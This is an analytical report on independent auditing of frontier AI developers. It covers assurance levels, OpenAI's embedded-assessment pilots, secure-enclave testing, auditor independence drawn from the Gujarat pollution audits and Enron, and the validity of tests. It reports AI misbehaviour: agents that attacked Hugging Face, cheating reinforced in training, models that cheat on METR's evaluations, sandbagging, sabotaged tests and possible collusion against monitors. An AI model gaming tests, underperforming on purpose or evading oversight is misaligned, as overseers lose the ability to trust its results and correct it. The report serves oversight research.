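In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators into their companies with employee-like access. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, set out conditions for such access.

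### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues base their AI Assurance Levels on depth of access, the audit's length and breadth, and how much the auditor takes on trust. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, plus some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Already achievable |
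| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, internal documents, staff across several departments | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, given heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, including to buildings and hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, given heavy investment |

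At AAL-1, auditors run private tests for dangerous abilities and make a limited attempt to break the safeguards. They can switch safety filters on and off and read the model's chain of thought, which many people would already call grey-box access. They also read documents and interview key staff. This work can reveal dangers that show up in standard tests, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documentation. It will miss abilities that only skilled prompting would reveal, undisclosed models, and deliberate concealment. As in an accountant's limited assurance, the auditors report what they did not find. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

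Auditors at AAL-2 rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, look for sandbagging, and attack the safeguards much more extensively. They check most or all of the company's safety case, its structured argument that a system is safe enough. They also compare release checklists and records of decisions with what staff say happened. These methods can expose negligence, weak security controls, and cherry-picked test results. The auditors still assume that the parts they sample are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run or a careful fraud. They might conclude that they had reproduced the company's tests of a model's abilities and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure.

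AAL-3 covers everything the company does. Auditors stay for years, watch major decisions as they happen, monitor models automatically, and have continuing access to internal messages about safety. They also use "compute accounting", which tracks what a company does with its computing power. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and verified records account for 95% of them. A hidden training run could then have used at most 360,000 chip-hours. Auditors can therefore state in an AAL-3 report that the company made no undisclosed run above an agreed size, but not that it made none. Such an audit should catch most concealment and corner-cutting, but it could fail if someone compromised the monitoring equipment or the hardware supply chain, or if several parties colluded.

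At AAL-4, assessors assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Several teams with no shared dependencies check its claims, inspect its buildings at short notice, and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for revealing computing power the company has not accounted for. The aim is to detect even fairly small hidden training runs and copies of models with the safeguards removed. An entirely new method of evasion, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography, could still defeat these checks. Assessors could conclude, for example, that a company kept to agreed limits on training a model for dangerous purposes, even allowing for attempts at evasion. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

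They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. They suggest that these could be the companies that produced a system in the past year that was within three months of the state of the art. The estimated costs are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle at the lower levels. Finding qualified auditors and companies willing to share secrets is probably harder than paying for the audits.

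The levels show what an auditor took on trust, but they do not include measurements of how many problems an audit at each level catches. A reader can reasonably expect an AAL-2 audit to catch more than an AAL-1 audit, but cannot say how much more. Audits with the same label could also differ in thoroughness, since one team might sample 5% of a company's records and another 50%. Companies can also promise an audit without naming a level. The White House deadlines listed by Stan commit each company only to "hire an external auditor", which a three-week AAL-1 engagement could satisfy.

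### Was AAL-2 ready by mid-2026?

The forecast of when AAL-2 audits would be feasible depended on investment in standard methods and in ways of protecting companies' intellectual property. It did not cover when companies would agree to such audits. The closest thing to an AAL-2 audit was a set of pilots at OpenAI, a few months after the forecast period ended.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo would send six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they would investigate whether models try to subvert the methods used to align and control them, during training, testing and internal use. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire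 would study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce would spend six weeks judging OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce staff could use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They could read raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, some of the internal evaluations, and documents from the safety case. They could ask for more access, but OpenAI would decide whether to grant it. Transluce promised to report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

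Much of this access resembles AAL-2, but six weeks is shorter than the months that AAL-2 requires at minimum. All four assessors were to concentrate on alignment, safeguards and monitoring, while AAL-2 also covers wider company practices, such as security. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, so a danger confined to such a model would appear only in the unredacted findings, which go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

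Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners, but notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge.

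A dispute over scope followed within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo will have deep access to too little of the company to support the conclusions it set out to test.

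The forecast therefore looks too optimistic about practice, though perhaps not about technology, since Transluce and Apollo needed permission, desks and secure laptops more than new inventions. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which might come closer to AAL-2. AAL-3 is therefore unlikely to be ready at about the same time, contrary to the most hopeful forecast.

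### How a true finding can mislead about the whole company

Even auditors with deep access can make abstraction errors, and Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds.

An auditor may examine only a developer's safest system. A frontier developer has many models, including research versions, copies adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Suppose an audit finds that the public chatbot has excellent safeguards, while engineers use a version without those safeguards to edit the company's own software. The finding is correct, but it is poor evidence about the company's most dangerous system.

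Settings may also change after the audit, even if the model stays the same. A product's behaviour depends on its instructions, filters and tools, and on the rules that decide which model answers each request. An assistant that could not leak private files in March might be able to in April because the company has connected it to customers' email. Even in March, the auditor may not have tested the real product, if the company supplied a special version for testing.

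Testing a model alone can make a company look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model might refuse to write a complete piece of malicious software but help with each of 20 harmless-looking steps, which an automated agent could then assemble. Conversely, a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls.

The last mistake is to judge a company's security by its public interface. A developer might limit how many requests customers can make, watch for abuse, and block harmful answers, yet store the model's weights on a poorly protected server. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without those protections. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have already had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

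To avoid these errors, auditors have to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Hardware records can point to a large training run that nobody mentioned. Interviews might show that managers routinely approve exceptions to a strict written policy. But there is no standard way to combine this evidence into one judgement about a company, and Brundage and colleagues say developing one will take more research. Meanwhile, an auditor who has examined only one system can at least list what would have to be true for the findings to apply to the company's other systems.

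### Why findings expire

If the maker of a hiring tool updates it every month but commissions an audit once a year, employers will use the audited version for one month in 12. Repeating the whole audit each month would solve this but cost far too much. At the estimated price of AAL-1, 12 audits a year would cost a frontier developer between $3.6 million and $7.2 million, and many of the checks would cover things that had not changed.

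Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing each part of a company at a pace that matches how fast it changes:

| What changes | Typical pace | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security, plans for handling incidents | Slow | A thorough assessment once or twice a year |
| Training runs, new releases, serious incidents | Occasional | A review whenever one happens |
| Model behaviour, settings, patterns of use | Constant | Automatic monitoring that raises an alert |

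Speed should not be the only consideration. A slow-changing control deserves frequent checks if its failure could be disastrous.

A proposed scheme called "live certification" would make findings lapse when they no longer hold. A certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the product. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the change. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an organisation must apply to amend its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

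Deciding what counts as a material change is harder for AI than in accounting, and there is no consensus on where to draw the line. Accountants can set a threshold in money, but switching off one filter in an AI system takes a single line of code and may matter more than months of retraining. If every small adjustment suspended a certificate, companies would seldom hold a valid one, but if only new models did, the auditor would miss changes like the email connection in the earlier example.

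Auditors can monitor some changes from outside. They might send the same questions to a model every day and compare the pattern of answers with the one recorded during the audit. A shift would suggest that the company had replaced or retrained the model. But researchers do not yet know this technique's limits well and have done little work on whether it can detect changes to a product's instructions or filters.

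Other methods need the company's cooperation. A "data diode" is a device that lets information flow in only one direction. It could regularly send an auditor evidence that a data centre was still running the audited model, without giving anyone a way to send commands in. A simpler solution is to keep auditors on the premises, as US regulators do at nuclear power plants and the largest financial institutions.

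These are mostly plans. At the end of 2025, companies often updated their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A test from last year may therefore be out of date even if the model it examined is still current.

### Can companies open up without losing their secrets?

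Companies worry more about trade secrets and theft as access deepens. An auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. Privacy law and export controls can also restrict who may see certain material. But most of the available solutions to these problems let the auditor examine the material where it is kept, so no copy has to leave the company's control.

On-site work has gone furthest in practice. In the Transluce pilot, OpenAI provides the workspace, devices and computing power, and it can screen visiting staff for security risks and conflicts of interest. This makes leaks less likely, but it gives OpenAI influence over who the assessors are and could let it watch them work. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments to prevent companies from observing or influencing tests, since a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass them.

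Clean rooms are used in mergers, where a small "clean team" may study sensitive information in a closed environment before the companies combine, and keep it from colleagues who could misuse it. An AI auditor could handle training methods the same way, so that staff who also assess a rival never see them. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing this practice, but do not present it as already tested by AI auditors. The company would still have to trust the clean team.

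Secure enclaves try to reduce the need for trust. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so that even the owner of the computer cannot read it. A test on a secret model with secret questions would work roughly like this:

1. The company or the assessor starts the enclave, and the chip signs a record of the software it is running.
2. Both sides check that record against the software they expect.
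3. The company uploads its model and the assessor uploads its questions, both in encrypted form.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, which may have some passages blacked out, and approves it.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

Protecting the assessor's confidential information matters as much as protecting the company's. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticises many earlier proposals for secure access for protecting the model but letting its owner see the audit.

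The 2024 pilot with Anthropic, OpenMined and the UK institute tested GPT-2, an old and freely available model, on only five rows of a public set of biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test took less than two hours once the model and data were in place. The partners showed that the procedure could work, but they did not try it with secrets that either side needed to protect.

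A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. AVERI encrypted the questions and judged the answers. The researchers also ran a test with Singapore's AI safety institute, using the institute's private prompts. They believe this was the first use of enclaves to protect both a company's proprietary, frontier-class model and another organisation's closed benchmark.

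AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip maker do not conspire against them, and here Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model. Google's services also signed and verified the record of what the enclave was running. Some of Google's code was proprietary and too difficult to replace, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without having all of it inspected. Trask and colleagues disclose these weaknesses and plan to work on them.

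The method also has to scale up, because the trial used a single Nvidia H100 chip and the largest models need clusters of chips. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews were the main source of delay. Standard contracts and reusable software could speed up both.

Even a perfect enclave would let an auditor answer only some questions. In the Google trial, the enclave kept the test secret, but AVERI judged the model by its answers, much as it would have with black-box access. Auditors can also use enclaves to run deeper tests on a model's internals, but enclaves cannot show whether staff ignore warnings or whether the company has another model elsewhere. For that, auditors still need interviews, records and time on the premises.

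Companies will still refuse some requests for access, and a few of those refusals will be justified. When a company withholds access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may do when a client restricts their work. The company could still keep the information private, but it could not expect a clean report on claims that auditors needed that information to check.

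## Can assessors be independent of the companies that pay them and grant them access?

The companies that signed up to the White House deadlines will hire their own auditors, and OpenAI decides which access requests to grant from the assessors in its offices. An assessor can depend on a company for money, for access, and for permission to ask certain questions and publish the answers. Its staff may also have worked for the company, hope to work there, or own its shares. Anyone who examines a company's secrets needs some cooperation from it, so no assessor can be completely independent. Rules can make assessors more independent, though, and the best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

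### How a report can bend without a lie

Suppose the auditor of the hiring tool finds that one group's pass rate is 79% of the highest group's, when the agreed minimum is 80%. A few applications were incomplete, and excluding them would raise the figure to 81%. An honest auditor could defend including or excluding them, but one who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to exclude them, and may sincerely believe that this is the better method.

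*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by those companies appeared to have more business at stake.

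An assessor that takes no fee may still need access to the company's next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this need puts implicit pressure on assessors to avoid findings that could lead to them losing access. Even without a threat from the developer, an evaluator might soften a sentence, or drop a test from its plan because it expects the developer to refuse. As fathomai points out, the access an evaluator receives shapes its whole method.

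Control over scope can limit even an assessor who feels no pressure, because the company can leave awkward questions out of the contract. Apollo Research has explained why developers might do this. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo doubts that it can sell assessments of training runs as help with debugging, because developers already look for the faults that bother them and their own engineers are better placed to find these. Developers have the least reason to look into the faults that most need an outsider. Control over publication has a similar effect, because a company can mislead by choosing which reports to release, even if each one is accurate.

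Individual assessors can have conflicts of interest too. Kahn reports that the few people qualified to audit AI often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing. An assessor might be too lenient with a possible employer. A former employee might accept an old colleague's explanation too readily, but would also know where to look for problems. Someone who still owns shares in the company could lose money if the report delayed a release.

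### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial Indian state, introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. In the class of plants that Duflo and her colleagues later studied, each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited three times a year to measure pollution and reported to the state regulator. The system included safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors whose reports proved inaccurate.

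The safeguards failed, and before the experiment began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for one of the trial's funders, estimates that a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, or roughly $430 to $850 at the time. The cost was at the top of that range for textile plants, which made up most of the sample. Yet plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

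The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat, that were subject to this kind of audit. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The reformed system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
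- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Independent technical teams made unannounced "backchecks" after a random 20% of audit visits, repeating the same measurements in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate third received 52,500 rupees, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate third 35,000.

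Near the end of the second year, the teams also backchecked a random sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
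| Particulate readings that backchecks found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than the backchecks (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reforms raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing 50% to 70% of the gap. Auditors became much more honest, but the surplus of readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) shows that some false reporting continued.

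Some auditors worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' reports under the two systems and found that the same auditors reported more truthfully for clients who had not chosen them than for clients who had. The reforms therefore did not work merely by attracting auditors who were more honest.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the researchers' own research network, puts the reduction in emissions at 28%.

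A second part of the experiment increased government inspections at some plants from about two a year to about four. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that remained between an inspection and any penalty.

The main uncertainty is which of the four changes mattered. The researchers introduced them together and cannot separate their effects experimentally, although they have weaker evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped by itself. Higher fees may also have given auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off. Gujarat's regulator still adopted most of the package. Its January 2015 scheme provided for random assignment, fixed fees and expert rechecks, according to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*.

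### What carries over to AI

AI assessors face the same basic conflict of interest when a developer picks and pays them. Gujarat's experience suggests that qualifications and the threat of losing a licence are not enough to prevent false reporting. Its auditors had the qualifications and faced that threat, but they reported falsely because they had no financial incentive to be accurate. Britain's plan to start by certifying individual assessors addresses competence, which the auditors in Gujarat seem to have had already.

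The regulator in Gujarat could also punish a plant that failed an audit. Where no authority acts on an AI assessor's findings, making the reports more honest may change little, just as the extra inspections changed little.

A greater difficulty is that AI assessments are harder to check than pollution readings. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney a few days later, and a much higher reading calls the auditor's into question. But two honest AI assessors could easily disagree about whether a model is deceptive, so paying them for accuracy might mean paying them to agree with whoever checks their work. Rechecks would work best where the developer can preserve a copy of the model and a second team can repeat a sample of the tests.

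Duflo and colleagues mention another way to check a monitor, from economic theory, in which the monitor's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An oversight body could adapt this idea by giving assessors a model with a hidden fault that it already knows about and testing whether they find it.

Random assignment is also harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and enough interchangeable auditors to cover them. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers and few organisations able to assess them. Developers would have to reveal valuable secrets to an assessor they had not chosen, perhaps one that also worked for a rival.

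### Enron and the reforms that followed

The energy company Enron hid its debts and collapsed in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, so challenging the accounts put both fees at risk. Several of Enron's finance staff, including its chief accounting officer, had come from Andersen. Andersen employees shredded Enron documents as investigators began looking into the company. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, too late to save the firm.

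Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act created the oversight board for auditors and banned them from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It moved the job of hiring and paying the auditor from the company's managers to a committee of independent directors. It also required the partners in charge of an audit to hand it over after five years, and members of an audit team to wait a year before taking certain senior posts at the client.

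Under the Act, a company still pays for its own audit, and even an independent committee works for the company. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in any field, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

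### What evaluators promise and what OpenAI's contracts allow

AI evaluators have begun to write their own rules. Eight organisations, among them METR, Transluce, AVERI and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, calls for evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer, and rules out payment that depends on results. Brundage and colleagues support both requirements but consider them insufficient, because an evaluator might still think that future work or access depends on favourable findings.

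SecureBio, a founding member that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, describes how it applies AEF-1 in *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The two documents are consistent on payment but differ considerably on publication.

| Matter | SecureBio's practice under AEF-1 | OpenAI's published terms and policy |
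|---|---|---|
| Who sees a draft | The developer, before publication | OpenAI, before publication |
| Who can stop publication | The developer may identify confidential business information, but may not redact results to hide unfavourable findings | The assessor needs OpenAI's written approval |
| Payment | Sometimes asks companies to cover costs, never on condition of a result | Offers payment to all assessors, never on condition of a result |
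| What readers learn | Funding, other conflicts, inadequate access, and whether redactions materially affect the conclusions | The agreement's own terms are confidential |

OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which are both proper reasons to ask for changes, and several critical reports have appeared after such reviews. But the main clause on publication requires OpenAI's written approval and does not limit the grounds for refusing it. A dispute about accuracy can also be partly about interpretation. For example, a developer might call it an error to say that a model "deceived" a tester, when the assessor considers this the most important finding.

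Another excerpt lets researchers publish results from the public version of a model without approval, but results from versions that OpenAI never released remain confidential. If an early version sabotaged a test and OpenAI then retrained it, an assessor could freely describe the well-behaved released version but would need permission to report the sabotage. In the same excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years for information that is not a trade secret, but by then the finding would be mainly of historical interest.

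OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual assessors may have obtained better terms. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release and published its own report on GPT-5.5, which suggests that the two sets of rules can coexist. Outsiders cannot easily find out how, because the standard terms are secret. OpenAI still deserves credit for publishing the excerpts. According to Brundage and colleagues, some third-party evaluations do not even reveal who the evaluators were.

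A weakness of AEF-1 is that evaluators wrote it and choose whether to follow it. An evaluator that refuses a contract on principle may lose the work to one that accepts it. A common standard helps only if so many evaluators follow it that developers cannot hire one that doesn't.

### Doubts about the Hugging Face review

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that METR took no payment for it. The doubts that followed were about the investigation's scope and access.

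MINT Research reports that terms agreed on 29 July excluded "How this behavior arose during training and how it could be addressed" from the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. noze gives a start date of 26 June but agrees that most of the work concerned that one week. On the day the review appeared, OpenAI disclosed that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to one of the models involved, and that training had then reinforced it. Readers had only OpenAI's account of this because the outside reviewers had agreed not to examine how the behavior arose in training.

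The investigators also had only six days in total at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that the investigators had needed AI to analyse the transcripts and had used a model responsible for some of the bad behaviour. The commenter added that this method would fail badly if models were really scheming together. Another commenter also found the limits surprising, but pointed out that OpenAI had planned for only two days and then invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data.

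These replies make bad faith look less likely, and the narrow scope let METR publish within a month of agreeing to it. METR also stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report noted. But METR evidently thought more was needed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months. METR's current assignment inside OpenAI, on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, comes closer to addressing those questions.

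After AVERI's encrypted test of Google's Gemini model in August, someone on X asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for the work. Brundage answered that AVERI had taken no compensation. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research, but it accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. AVERI would otherwise have to pay for this use. Accepting it from several rivals reduces AVERI's dependence on any one, though not on the industry as a whole. AVERI gave Google its findings on the model in confidence, and neither published a safety score. This was reasonable because the pilot was meant to try out the method, but it means that the public cannot judge how frank AVERI was.

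### Who should choose and pay the assessor?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and every assessor could adopt it immediately. Readers learn from it that a conflict exists, but they can seldom work out how far the conflict changed the conclusion. If developers pay every assessor, readers also cannot turn to one without this conflict.

Limits on revenue from one client go further. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields typically cap it at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Under a 10% limit, an assessor would need at least $10 million in total fees to accept a $1 million audit, roughly the cost of AAL-2. Under a 15% limit, it would need about $6.7 million. An assessor whose only clients were the six companies in the White House agreement, all paying equal fees, would earn 16.7% of its fees from each and exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need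 a higher threshold, or that assessors could take on other kinds of client.

The limits suit large professional services firms, but Andersen would have met them. The $52 million Enron paid was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $8 billion. The firm could have survived without Enron's fees, but the partners who ran the account had far more to lose. A limit for AI assessors should therefore also apply to the team or office that does the work.

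Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest from staff moving between auditors and the companies they audit, but not those from the auditor's fee or contract. Brundage and colleagues want people to wait both before auditing a former employer and before joining a company they have audited.

Having an outside body assign assessors addresses the conflict of interest more directly. Brundage has raised the idea of a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", which resembles the Gujarat reform. The body might be a regulator or the proposed overseer of AI auditors. A developer could object to an assessor with a specific conflict, such as current work for a competitor, but could not choose its favourite. The body would also have to set the fee, or developers could still reward a friendly assessor with a generous budget.

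The money could also come from a common pool. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, with the first contributions coming from founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Assessors would then no longer be paid directly by the company they assess. But if the companies also controlled the fund, an assessor that angered one of them might worry about losing work from all of them. Independent trustees, or a compulsory levy with a public administrator, would be safer. A $1 million audit of each of the six companies would cost $6 million in total, which is a small sum for this industry.

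Brundage and colleagues consider payment by insurers or regulators particularly promising. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has good reason to want an accurate report. It has less reason to care about harms that its policies exclude. Public funding could pay for assessing those harms too, but it does not guarantee access, since even the UK AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation.

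None of these payment schemes gives an assessor a right of access. A randomly chosen auditor paid from a public fund could still spend half the engagement waiting for documents. Payment reforms therefore also need either standard contract terms covering access, scope and the right to publish, or a law that compels companies to cooperate. In Gujarat, for example, auditors could enter the plants because a court had ordered the audits.

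For frontier AI, the most promising arrangement is for developers to pay set fees to an independent body, which assigns the assessors and has a second team recheck a sample of their work. This is the closest option to the combination of measures that has experimental support. Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend any payment model, because there is little evidence about most of them, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. The deadline in December 2026 is instead for companies to hire auditors themselves.

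Assessment habits formed now may be hard to change, and a badly designed system could be worse than a slow start. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than people. For instance, a company that chose a lenient auditor might later cite the auditor's report in court as proof that it had taken care.

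### Would strict rules leave enough assessors?

The main practical objection is that strict rules would exclude most of the people who can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, including about 15 to 20 at Apollo and 21 to 50 at METR. If Apollo has not grown since, the six people it is sending to OpenAI are about a third of its staff. Many experts in the field own shares in frontier developers, and former employees of private developers may be unable to sell theirs at short notice.

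Brundage and colleagues propose barring only lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. A recent employee of the company could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, under a lead auditor with no such tie. Owning a developer's shares through an investment fund would count as an indirect interest, and the rules for indirect interests still need working out.

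This is a sensible compromise, because an industry with a handful of frontier developers does not need many lead auditors. A company or an audit firm could abuse it by appointing a respectable lead who signs whatever a conflicted subcontractor writes. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to put their names to their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. The lead would also need enough technical knowledge to challenge the subcontractor, so the compromise only partly solves the shortage.

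Independence rules can also enlarge the pool of assessors if they come with decent pay. In Gujarat, good auditors had been leaving a market that rewarded cheap, favourable reports. When the researchers offered a fixed fee that covered honest work, auditors volunteered in both years to audit more plants than there were in the reformed system. AI developers pay so well that a fund for independent audits would have to offer much more than the tests cost to run.

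## How reliable are the tests that assessors run?

An assessor that is independent of the developer can still mislead readers if its tests are poor. A test might not measure what its name suggests, or the assessor might not get the model to show everything it can do. The model's training data might include the test questions, or test conditions might differ too much from real use.

### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

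*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for language models. It gives the example of a mathematics exam for people without calculators, which uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on it and still struggle with larger numbers, so its score would be weak evidence of general mathematical ability. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity.

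The review covered papers from leading conferences up to 2024. Most defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and without these a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead is more than chance. These were research benchmarks, and assessors' private tests may be better, but an assessor who uses a research benchmark is also subject to its faults.

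Cheating can make even a well-designed test invalid. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

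The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removed data from some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use. METR rightly concluded that none of these numbers was a robust measurement, but a less careful assessor could have published either the 11.3-hour or the 270-hour figure without saying anything false.

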